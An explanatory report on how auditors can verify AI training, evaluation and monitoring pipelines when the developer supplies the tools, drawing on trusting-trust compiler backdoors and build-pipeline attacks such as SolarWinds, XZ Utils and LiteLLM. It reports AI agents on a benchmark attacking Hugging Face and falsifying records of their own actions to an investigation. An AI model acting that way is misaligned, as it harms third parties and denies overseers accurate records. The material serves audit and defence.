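# Verifying AI training and monitoring pipelines with tools supplied by the developer

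## What an auditor has to trust when the developer supplies the tools

In an AI audit, an outside party (the verifier) checks the claims of an AI developer (the verified party) about its models, training or safeguards. The verifier may be a private auditor, an evaluation organisation or a regulator. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In such arrangements, the verifier often works with software that the developer wrote or chose. Older research in computer security offers some remedies for this problem. One is the reproducible build, which gives the same output, bit for bit, to anyone who starts from the same source and declared environment. Another is diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds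 a compiler with a second, independent compiler and compares the result with the original. How much of an AI audit these remedies can cover is an open question.

In a simple hypothetical audit, a developer says that it filtered private medical records out of a model's training data, that the finished model cannot recite such records, and that a monitor read every session of the company's internal coding agents in March. The developer gives the auditor the training code, a script that reruns the recitation test, and the monitor's log. Every check passes. The auditor finds the filtering step in the code, gets the published score when she runs the script, and sees that the log has entries for every day of March and no unresolved alerts.

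The auditor now knows that the developer's code, script and log agree with one another and with the developer's public statements. A company that had forgotten the filter, misreported the score or let the monitor crash for a week would probably have failed these checks. But she would have seen the same results if different code had trained the model, if the script had sent its questions to another model or scored the answers wrongly, or if the log lacked sessions that never reached the monitor.

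### Source, executables and checkpoints

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler translates into an executable that a processor can run. Few people can read an executable, so most code reviewers read the source and trust the translation. A build is the whole procedure that turns source into a finished executable: fetching the libraries (ready-made code) that the program needs, compiling, and joining the results. The compilers, libraries and build programs together make up the toolchain. Much AI code is in Python, which an interpreter runs without a separate build, but the interpreter and the numerical libraries it uses were themselves compiled. Compilers are also compiled programs, which allows the trusting-trust attack, in which a subverted compiler inserts hidden code into what it compiles, including later versions of itself, while its source looks clean.

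Engineers compare files using hashes, short strings that a program computes from each file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical, but not that the files are any good.

A trained AI model is harder to verify than ordinary software. Training produces weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and the developer saves copies of them as checkpoints. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes these trained artifacts from ordinary ones like scripts and configuration files, which a reviewer can understand by reading them or regenerate from source. An independent party can rebuild an ordinary program and treat a different hash as a warning. This check fails by default for a checkpoint, because two runs of the same training procedure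 on the same machines give different weights.

Part of the reason is that computers round numbers, and the result depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, may add long columns of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the tiny differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs with the same data and code can produce different checkpoints. An auditor can therefore use a hash to confirm that a checkpoint is the same file as last week, but not to learn anything about the data or code that produced it.

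### Where the developer's tools enter the pipeline

Developers first collect text and other training data, clean it, remove duplicates and split it into the small units that a model reads. How much of this an auditor sees depends on the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, envisage auditors receiving written attestations about training in an audit of a few weeks, and subsets of the training data in one that lasts months. Whoever draws a subset will normally use the developer's own software.

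An auditor can study the training code, which reads the data and adjusts the weights, but that code depends on a framework such as PyTorch, compilers that produce GPU instructions, libraries that coordinate thousands of chips, and drivers. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that covers the whole pipeline, and found that it pulls in 11,508 packages and totals roughly 392 million lines of code, more than any auditor will read. The developer did not write most of this code, but it chose the versions and ran the build.

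Training produces checkpoints, and tracking software records the settings, datasets and measurements as it runs. Cesarano and Monperrus regard this record as the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced, because nobody can ordinarily regenerate the same checkpoint. But the record comes from the developer, and the auditor may have little to check it against.

Testers evaluate a model through an evaluation harness, the software that supplies the prompts, gives the model its tools and memory, sets how often it may retry, and scores the answers. An auditor who brings her own questions may still have to send them through the developer's interface. Brundage and colleagues propose ambitious access for auditors, but even they want the audited company to provide technical support for the auditing tools.

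The developer usually changes the model again for deployment. Engineers may round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, compile the model for the chips that will serve it, and add standing instructions, filters and rules that route requests. These changes can alter the model's numerical behaviour even though the product keeps the same name. The last stage is monitoring, in which software, often itself an AI model, reads a system's activity and flags problems. The developer decides which systems send it data, and the auditor generally sees its results afterwards in a log.

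### Four questions

The imaginary audit ran together several questions that need separate answers:

1. Does the executable match its source?
2. Is the source itself acceptable?
3. Is this what actually ran?
4. Was everything shown?

An executable can fail to match its source without anyone acting in bad faith. InfoQ (2025) described three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models that summer. One was a latent bug that made a compiler for Google's TPU chips mistranslate a step in choosing the model's next word. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A reviewer could not have found the problem by reading the source for that step. Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling address this kind of mismatch, but they appear to address nothing else on the list.

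Even with a faithful compiler, someone has to judge whether the source code is acceptable. The recitation test's script might, for example, count a record with one misspelt name as "not recited". A perfect build would carry that rule into the executable, so someone has to read the script and object to the rule.

An auditor may have good source code and a matching executable while the company's servers run something else. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this configuration drift, in which the checkpoint stays the same but a filter threshold, tool permission or routing rule has changed since the audit, or never matched the copy the auditor tested. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model that worsened responses in Claude Code, the company's coding product, and in two related products, but did not affect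 the API (the direct programming interface to the model). An auditor who tested only through the API would have missed the decline. The usual remedy is an attestation, a signed statement of how an artifact was made or what ran, issued by a build system or the hardware. This helps, but the verifier then has to trust whoever controls the signing.

Completeness is harder still to verify, because a set of genuine records can mislead an auditor if some are missing or cover only part of what they describe. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) summarizes this as "Integrity is not coverage" and illustrates it with measurements from a provider of verification infrastructure. The provider had fetched and hashed the contents of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the contents, and 74 of those had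 returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the point at which the provider's instrument stopped reading. Each hash was correct for the bytes read, and an auditor could have had it signed and witnessed, but it covered only the beginning of the file.

The closest real counterpart to the imaginary audit is an investigation from the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they had to rely on OpenAI for. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. It selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and later provided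 an overlapping set of 1,196 from a simpler search. It also provided GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

The researchers did test whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. This seems a sensible check that other auditors could copy. However, the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI, so the researchers established only that two of the developer's records agreed.

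### Error, tampering and deception

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is worried about. The mildest worry is honest error, such as the Anthropic faults of 2025. *Anthropic*, a blog post on the episode by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's admission that its own evaluations missed the degradation. An auditor who reran those evaluations would presumably have missed it too.

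Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much a second check helps when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose the developer's check and the auditor's check each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10%, two independent checks both miss the fault 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 this rises to 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 it is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and Ghanem and Al-Bander are writing about AI auditors that share a model family or guardrails with the system under audit, but the formula also applies to a shared compiler or test script.

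When an outsider tampers with the tools, the developer is also a victim and has every reason to help the auditor. Early in 2026, attackers used the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for calling AI models, to publish a backdoored release. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a compromised pipeline can attach valid signatures to malicious output, because the legitimate build system produced it. An independent rebuild on clean machines is a natural test for this kind of tampering.

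In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" had apparently returned "SPOOFTEST". All the instances found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were not outsiders, and there is no sign that OpenAI was deceiving anybody. For an auditor, the case still belongs with outside tampering, because the agents, rather than OpenAI, had altered the records that OpenAI handed over.

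Deception by the developer is the hardest of the three to rule out, because the developer controls the source, the build, the hashes and the log. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied one form of it. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, then trained a detector to recognise when a developer had answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal values was decisive, and the values nearest the input helped most. However, these were toy models, and in a real audit the internal values would normally also reach the auditor through the developer's software.

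A formally independent auditor may still have to trust the developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what components the auditor and developer share, and who could have altered the evidence, then take the lowest grade as the result. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 0 if it runs the developer's model on the developer's self-reported logs. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into "AI assurance levels". They think only the highest level could rule out serious deception, and in January 2026 they judged that level infeasible.

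Each kind of evidence addresses some of these worries better than others. Recorded cases mostly involve outsiders, because victims are more likely to publish than deceivers. They show that an attack is possible and how someone noticed it, but they can't be used to calculate how often attacks happen, because unnoticed attacks are missing. A mathematical proof covers both bugs and fraud if its assumptions hold, but an auditor may not be able to ensure that they hold on machines the developer runs. Measurements of deployed software are mainly useful for understanding honest error. They also help in judging suspected tampering, since a mismatch between builds is weak evidence of tampering if honest builds often fail to match. In experiments, researchers do the cheating themselves, so they can measure detection rates, but only for the cheats they thought to try. Inspections are closest to a real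 audit, but they usually depend on the developer's cooperation, and finding no deception is weak evidence of honesty if the developer chose what to hand over.

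## Recorded cases of compilers that inserted hidden code

### The Air Force evaluation of Multics

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run Secret and Top Secret work on one computer at the Pentagon, and was considering Multics, a time-sharing operating system from Honeywell. Karger and Schell broke into Multics for the Air Force and described how in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). Their report also gave the first published account of a compiler that could pass hidden code on to later versions of itself.

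Karger and Schell considered how an intruder could keep access to Multics after the maintainers fixed the flaw that let him in. He could leave a trap door, a hidden change that lets him back in. A trap door placed in an executable doesn't show in source listings, but it disappears when someone recompiles that part of the system. Karger and Schell pointed out that an intruder could get round this by altering the compiler to detect when it was compiling part of the supervisor, the most privileged part of Multics, and add the trap door each time. Honeywell's compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so it could also alter new versions of itself in the same way. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, which had taken 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time in all, and thought that even several hundred times as much would be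 nominal for a foreign agent.

They never built the altered compiler, but they planted ordinary trap doors directly in executables. One, on the Multics system at MIT, let anyone who supplied a 72-bit password read or overwrite the supervisor's memory. They reset the modification dates that the maintainers checked, and moved the trap door to another routine when they learned that the first was due for recompilation. After the Air Force briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, the company removed the trap door by recompiling the second routine.

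Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that they had put another trap door, a harmless one, into the version of Multics for Honeywell's newer machine, and had confirmed that Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. The 1974 report had hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after the report was published, when it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at a General Motors site.

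The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system itself. Recompiling would have removed the trap doors that Karger and Schell planted, but if the Air Force used Honeywell's compiler, it would not have removed the compiler trap door they had only described.

### Thompson's lecture

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous when he accepted the Turing Award in 1983. His published lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), credits the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. The document was the Multics report, and Karger and Schell later gave him a new copy.

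Thompson began with a harmless example of how the executable of a compiler written in its own language can hold information that is no longer in its source. In C, programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source can handle this with a line that amounts to "for \n, output \n", because the existing compiler already contains the number that \n stands for. To add a new symbol, such as \v for a vertical tab, the programmer first writes its number, 11, into the source, then builds and installs the new compiler. She can then replace the 11 with \v and build again. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler will contain it.

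A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson described a C compiler that recognised its own source and that of login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When it compiled login, it added code that accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's real one. When it compiled its own source, it added the code for recognising both programs, using an old technique for writing a program that prints its own text. Thompson's procedure was to compile the altered source once, install the resulting executable, and then restore the original source.

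The source of login contains no backdoor, so a suspicious inspector who reads it will find nothing wrong. If she recompiles login, the compiler puts the backdoor back. The compiler's source is clean too, but if she recompiles the compiler, the old executable gives the new one the code that recognizes login and the compiler. To find the backdoor, she would have to study the executables or use a compiler from somewhere else. Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" gives protection from untrusted code, and added that he could equally have picked an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode.

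### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson did not mention in the lecture that colleagues had used such a compiler. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, pieced the story together from the many versions told by Thompson and others. The PWB group, another Unix team at Bell Labs, copied the altered compiler in about 1975, and the group's login program eventually acquired the backdoor. But the compiler grew each time the group recompiled it. They experimented until the self-reproduction broke, which left them with a clean compiler.

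The witnesses disagree about how much the group understood. In the mailing-list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, Thompson (2021) wrote that the extra byte was his own bug and that he was not sure whether the group ever realised what was going on. He was replying to Douglas McIlroy, who thought they had found the backdoor without looking for it. Linderman (2021), in the same thread, remembered that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the routines in the compiler's executable and noticed one that was missing from the source.

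In an older version of the story, told by Schneier (2006) in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim never noticed the backdoor, even after disassembling the executables (turning them back into readable instructions), because the compiler had also rigged the disassembler. The code that Thompson kept alters only login and the compiler, which fits Linderman's memory better, but Thompson did not save the version that PWB ran. These are recollections of events more than forty years earlier, but it seems clear that the compiler grew, the group noticed, and the backdoor stopped working.

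Nobody seems to have recorded how long the backdoor took to reach login. *“Unix Support Group” event*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain compromises, relies on secondary sources and puts it within a month. It lists no reported harm. It also names a different Bell Labs team as the victim, which Cox thinks is a mistake. Cox rejects rumours that the backdoor escaped from Bell Labs, because Thompson told him that it could not have and because the login name in the rumour does not fit how the code works.

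The code became public in 2023, after Thompson said at a conference that March that no one had ever asked him for it and Cox requested a copy. It consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script, and file dates indicate that it was written by June 1975. Cox ran it on an emulator of Unix from that period. The altered compiler was 12,918 bytes, about a fifth larger than the clean one at 10,724. He then rebuilt the compiler and login from clean source and was still able to log in with the secret password. This version lacks the bug that made PWB's copy grow.

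### The Induc virus

The Induc virus of 2009 spread through the programming environment Delphi. *A short history of Induc*, on the security company Kaspersky's site Securelist, reports that when an infected program ran on a computer with Delphi 4, 5, 6 or 7, the virus replaced the compiled copy of a standard library with one that contained its own code. It then deleted the altered source code. Every program the developer compiled afterwards carried the virus, which had no other effect.

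Unlike Thompson's hidden code, the virus reproduced without modifying the compiler program, spreading from one developer's computer to the next inside finished software. The developer was otherwise in much the same position as the inspector in Thompson's example, because her own source was clean and recompiling it on the same computer put the hidden code back. Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, thought that Thompson's lecture had influenced the virus.

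Induc infected many legitimate, popular programs. Kaspersky found infected versions of the media player AIMP and the messaging program QIP, and infected software on CDs given away with magazines. Bitdefender (2009) named the payment program WebMoney Keeper Classic and four others. Some Brazilian programs for stealing bank details also had the virus, presumably because their developers had compiled them with infected copies of Delphi. Induc was among the 70 most common malicious programs on Kaspersky's network the day after the company's software began to detect it. Securelist's suggestion that there might be millions of copies was a guess.

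A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified the virus on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. He traced infected files back to January of that year, and Kaspersky had some that it dated to November or December 2008. The virus would therefore have gone undetected for eight or nine months, although Securelist also says "more than a year". Delphi did not store the dates needed to settle this. Securelist says the virus escaped notice because it did nothing that antivirus software looked for, such as stealing data or opening network connections. When EurekaLog (2009), a maker of debugging tools for Delphi, sent an infected program to the antivirus company Symantec, Symantec replied that the file "contains no malicious code".

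Infected software also passed checks meant to catch alterations. Some vendors had listed infected programs in their databases of files known to be clean. QIP tested itself at every start against a checksum, which works much like a hash. The virus had entered during compilation, so the checksum was computed from the infected program. Infected copies passed the test, while copies that antivirus software had cleaned failed it. An auditor who compares a file with the supplier's published hash could be misled in the same way if the tampering happened before the supplier computed the hash.

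It is not known who wrote Induc. The 2009 virus looks like a trial run compared with an openly criminal variant that appeared in August 2011. Lipovský found that the later variant infected removable drives and downloaded other malicious software, including a program for stealing passwords.

### XcodeGhost

Developers build iPhone and Mac apps with Apple's program Xcode. In 2015 the installer was nearly 3 gigabytes, and downloads from Apple's servers could be very slow in China, so some developers got it elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* traced altered copies to a file-sharing service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Someone had posted links to them on popular forums for developers about six months earlier.

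The company found extra files in every version from 6.1 to 6.4. The main one imitated CoreServices, a basic Apple library that almost all complex apps use, and Xcode built it into apps without their developers' knowledge. The infected apps sent information such as the device's name, type, language and country to the attackers' servers. Palo Alto Networks called this the first compiler malware on Apple's desktop system, but as in the Induc case, the attackers had changed library files, not the compiler program. The hidden code did not copy itself into other developers' tools.

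Chinese developers disclosed the problem on the social network Weibo in mid-September 2015. Palo Alto Networks dates the disclosure to 16 September, while Antiy's *Analysis and Review of Xcode Unofficial Supply Chain Pollution Incident (XcodeGhost)* (2015) dates the start of public attention to the 14th. By then Apple's reviewers had approved infected apps for the App Store. Palo Alto Networks thought the apps passed review because the added code did nothing especially harmful.

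Counts of the affected apps rose quickly. Palo Alto Networks confirmed two in its first report. A few days later, Fortune (2015) reported a count of 344 by the Chinese security firm Qihoo360 and said that Apple had declined to give a number. Another security firm, FireEye, soon put the total above 4,000. Apple's figures became public years later, in emails from its court case with the games company Epic. According to Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, Apple staff had counted more than 2,500 affected apps, which 128 million customers had downloaded 203 million times. About 18 million of them were in the United States, and 55% were in China.

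Apple's figures are probably the best available, since it could see its own download records. But the emails mark the totals "LTD", presumably for "life to date", so they may include people who downloaded an app only before it became infected. The totals also don't measure harm. Tencent, whose messaging app WeChat was affected, said a preliminary investigation had found no theft of users' information or money, and Apple said it had no information to suggest that anyone had used the code maliciously.

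### What an independent build would have exposed

In all four cases, the people responsible for the hidden code appear to have acted deliberately. In the Induc and XcodeGhost cases, though, the companies that delivered it to the public did not know it was there. The cases differ more in what it would have taken to find the code by rebuilding the software.

| Case | Self-reproducing? | Who planted it | What would have exposed it |
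|---|---|---|---|
| Multics trap doors | No | Air Force testers | Recompiling the altered routine and comparing |
| Thompson's compiler | Yes, through rebuilds of the compiler | Thompson, as an experiment | A comparison that brings in an unrelated compiler |
| Induc | Yes, from computer to computer | Unknown author | A build with a clean copy of Delphi |
| XcodeGhost | No | Unknown attackers | A build with Apple's own copy of Xcode |

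Thompson's compiler is difficult to detect. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that recompiling the source can reveal a swapped executable, provided that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. This test fails if the compiler itself was altered. On Cox's emulator, the altered compiler translated its clean source into an exact copy of itself, once a trivial difference in a file name had disappeared, so an inspector who compared hashes would have found a match. She also can't simply repeat the build with an unrelated compiler and compare the results, because two unaltered compilers normally produce different executables from the same source. Wheeler uses diverse double-compiling to get around this problem.

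Induc and XcodeGhost could have been detected more simply, by building the same program again with a clean copy of the same version of the tools and comparing the two builds. Two developers who had both downloaded Xcode from the same forum link could have compared their builds and found no sign of XcodeGhost. A second build is therefore an independent check only if its tools come from a separate source, even if a different person makes it on a different computer.

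XcodeGhost could also be detected with an easier test. Palo Alto Networks checked Apple's digital signature on the altered installers and found the extra files, and any developer could have done the same. But this test only detects tampering by someone other than the supplier. If the supplier had added the files itself, its signature would have covered them.

### What the record leaves out

Recorded cases leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and some of the recorded ones were found partly by luck. One was discovered because a trap door returned a strange error, and another because a bug made the compiler grow. Wheeler warns on his website, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that it would be unwise to expect future attackers to leave such a bug.

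Even so, self-reproducing compiler backdoors may really be rare. Cox argues that there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain, since programmers can easily download and run code from strangers that almost nobody checks. Attackers can also tamper with a company's build system, and Wheeler cites the software maker SolarWinds as an example. Self-reproducing backdoors are also fragile, because the compiler has to recognise particular programs. Wheeler notes that it can fail to do so if their source changes, although an attacker can prepare for that by having the compiler look for several things.

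An AI auditor would worry most about a developer that rigged its own compiler to deceive its inspectors. There appears to be no public record of a software supplier planting a self-reproducing backdoor against its own inspectors. Wheeler's page, which he has updated into 2026, lists real and claimed attacks on toolchains and includes no such case. Most of the entries describe attacks by outsiders. In the ShadowHammer operation, disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the development software of at least three games companies so that it built a tampered library into their products.

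The nearest thing to a malicious version of Thompson's compiler is an anecdote that Wheeler repeats from an online answer by Mike Stute. Stute described a university computer on which a former graduate student had altered the compiler to reinsert its own hidden code and a backdoor in the login program. Nobody seems to have confirmed the story, and the student was not the compiler's supplier.

Suppliers have shipped hidden code by simpler means. In about 1994 a developer at Borland added an account to the company's InterBase database, with a fixed password that gave complete control to anyone who knew it. Jim Starkey, who had founded InterBase but left before this, believed the purpose was to let one part of the software communicate with another. The account stayed in the product for more than six years. Borland published the source in July 2000, and outside programmers found the account within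 six months. In a milder case that came to light in 2016, a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio had been adding calls for usage reporting to the programs it compiled, by default and with little documentation. Wheeler says that diverse double-compiling would not typically detect this sort of code, because the technique only shows that a compiler matches its source.

A supplier seldom needs a compiler like Thompson's to hide code. If no outsider sees the source, the supplier can put the hidden code there, as in InterBase. If inspectors read the source but accept the supplier's executable, the supplier can build the executable from different source. The self-reproducing compiler is useful when inspectors insist on rebuilding the software but use the supplier's tools, as the Air Force could have done under its contract with Honeywell. Inspectors rarely insist on rebuilding. Cox observes that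 even for open-source systems, almost nobody checks whether the distributed executables match the source, so suppliers have had little reason to try the attack.

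## Recorded cases of tampered builds and releases

In the best-known attacks on software suppliers since 2020, the attackers changed either the source code that a compiler received or the package that users downloaded. The compilers themselves worked correctly.

Programmers usually keep their source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. To make a release, someone copies the code from the repository and often packs it into an archive. A build server compiles it, the supplier signs the result with a cryptographic key, and users install it from a website or package index. An inspector who reads the repository sees only the first stage of this process. The four attacks below entered at different stages.

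### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020, attackers got a backdoor, later named Sunburst, into Orion's official updates. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the malicious program that inserted the backdoor.

Sunspot ran on a build server and checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. If so, it saved a copy of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and put an altered version in its place just before the compiler read it. Microsoft's build tools compiled the altered file with all the others, and Sunspot then restored the original. The compiled product therefore contained code that was not in the repository, and a programmer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong.

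The attackers seem to have worried most about causing a build error, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. Sunspot checked the original file's hash before replacing it, to make sure the altered code was compatible with that version. The altered code also suppressed compiler warnings that might have appeared in the build logs.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), attackers put harmless test code in an October 2019 update to SolarWinds' Orion software, apparently to find out whether anyone would notice. By February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds signed the finished updates and sent them out through its normal update process, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

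Nobody outside SolarWinds could have rebuilt Orion and compared the results, because its source is not public. SolarWinds could have done so on a separate, clean machine, and would probably have found the backdoor if two untampered builds of Orion gave the same output. A second build on the same server would not have exposed it, because the Sunspot malware would have altered that build too. An auditor of a closed-source AI developer is in much the same position as SolarWinds' customers, unless the developer gives her the source and lets her build it somewhere else.

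SolarWinds customers began receiving the backdoored updates in March 2020. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, found the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in to its own network. The backdoor might have been found earlier. SC Media reported that SolarWinds had since identified two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared to be related to the attack. Most customers had little to notice because, according to SecurityWeek, the attackers used further malicious software against only a few hundred of them.

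### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files. Most versions of Linux include its library, liblzma, which other programs load, sometimes indirectly. On some Linux systems, one of those programs is sshd, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor aimed at sshd. Analysts later found that it would have let someone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine.

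Someone using the name Jia Tan made both releases. Jia Tan had begun contributing in late 2021, gained the trust of the project's longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, and been publishing releases since 2023. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

The backdoor had two parts. Most of the hidden code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files that did nothing by themselves. The second part was an altered build script that extracted this code and added it to the library during compilation. Jia Tan left the altered script out of the repository and added it when packing the release archives, so the archives differed from the published source.

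A reviewer who compared the archive with the repository would have found the altered script among many harmless differences. Projects like XZ Utils usually generate some build scripts while preparing a release and include them in the archive so that users don't need the tools that make them. A file missing from the repository was therefore not enough to make anyone suspicious. Linux distributions, which assemble and compile complete Linux systems, normally started from the archive.

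Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He was running small performance tests on a pre-release version of Debian, a Linux distribution, and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. He noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that should have failed at once. A login that used to take about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He profiled sshd and found that it spent much of the time in liblzma, in code that the profiler could not match to any named function. He also remembered some odd memory errors in automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after software updates.

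Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he traced the problem back to the XZ Utils project itself. He published his findings on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release of version 5.6.0. By then, the affected versions had spread mostly to test and pre-release editions of Linux. If the backdoor had not caused a half-second delay, it would probably have gone into the stable editions that run on servers.

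Whether an independent rebuild would have exposed the backdoor depends on the source and build procedure used. A library built from the repository would have lacked the hidden code and differed from the distributed one. Rebuilding from the release archive with the distribution's own build procedure would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and the hashes could have matched. Freund found that the script added the code only on one common type of Linux machine, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (the formats most distributions use). Someone who compiled the archive by hand would therefore have got a clean library, and might have blamed their settings for the difference from the distributed one.

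In AI audits, the auditor often receives code as a package prepared by the developer. Like the distributions that built XZ Utils from the archive, she can confirm that the package produces the executable, but not that the package matches the code the developer's engineers work on and review. To check that, she needs to see the repository and its history.

The signature was no help, because Jia Tan had signed the archives and was entitled to.

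### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than a hundred AI models. Many companies also run it as a server that holds their keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it attractive to thieves.

The March attack on LiteLLM began when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems and that LiteLLM's build pipeline used. This exposed an access token for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install libraries, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March the attackers used the token to publish versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM with code that stole passwords and access keys.

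Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own account, that the attackers appear to have bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was unaffected, so the packages first differed from the source at the last step before publication. The attackers got in through the build pipeline, where the token leaked, but the pipeline doesn't seem to have built the malicious packages. Cesarano and Monperrus's warning that a compromised pipeline can sign malicious output applies better to the October attack.

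A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The bug made the code start copies of itself in an endless loop, which crashed the machines it ran on, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes. One of these machines belonged to the company FutureSearch. Callum McMahon confirmed the malware with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, reported it to PyPI, and later published his Claude transcripts (Willison, 2026). Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* adds that the attackers then tried to disrupt the response by flooding the public GitHub discussion of the problem with spam and using stolen maintainer accounts to close it.

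Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. But Integrity360 says FutureSearch made its discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload, and McMahon's transcript shows that version 1.82.8 was still on PyPI when he checked. Dholakia and Jaffer also advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM up to 16:00 to check for infection. The 40-minute figure therefore looks too low, unless the discovery time is wrong.

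The most precise download count covers a similar window. Using PyPI's public data, Daniel Hnyk found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes (Willison, 2026). Hnyk also identified 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Some people who installed the malware had therefore probably never heard of LiteLLM. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though exposed credentials were not necessarily used.

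Afterwards, LiteLLM's staff downloaded the packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) that they had published over several months and compared each one with the matching version in the repository. Dholakia and Jaffer list 20 packages and 20 images, all of which matched. An independent checker could have made the same comparison all along, and it would presumably have flagged the two malicious versions at once, because the added code was not in the repository.

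Signatures might also have helped users detect the March attack on LiteLLM. The project began signing its container images only after the attack, and its build pipeline does not seem to have signed the PyPI packages. If it had, users who expected a signature could have noticed that the attackers' direct uploads lacked one.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March to close this gap. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary by the Korean PyTorch community, lists a separate repository for releases, signed container images and PyPI's trusted publishing, which ties uploads to a particular build pipeline. LiteLLM also announced it was adding build provenance, a form of attestation, so that users could verify that a release came from the company.

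On 21 October, attackers got LiteLLM's new release pipeline to publish malware. LiteLLM confirms in *What we are changing after October 21* that the pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

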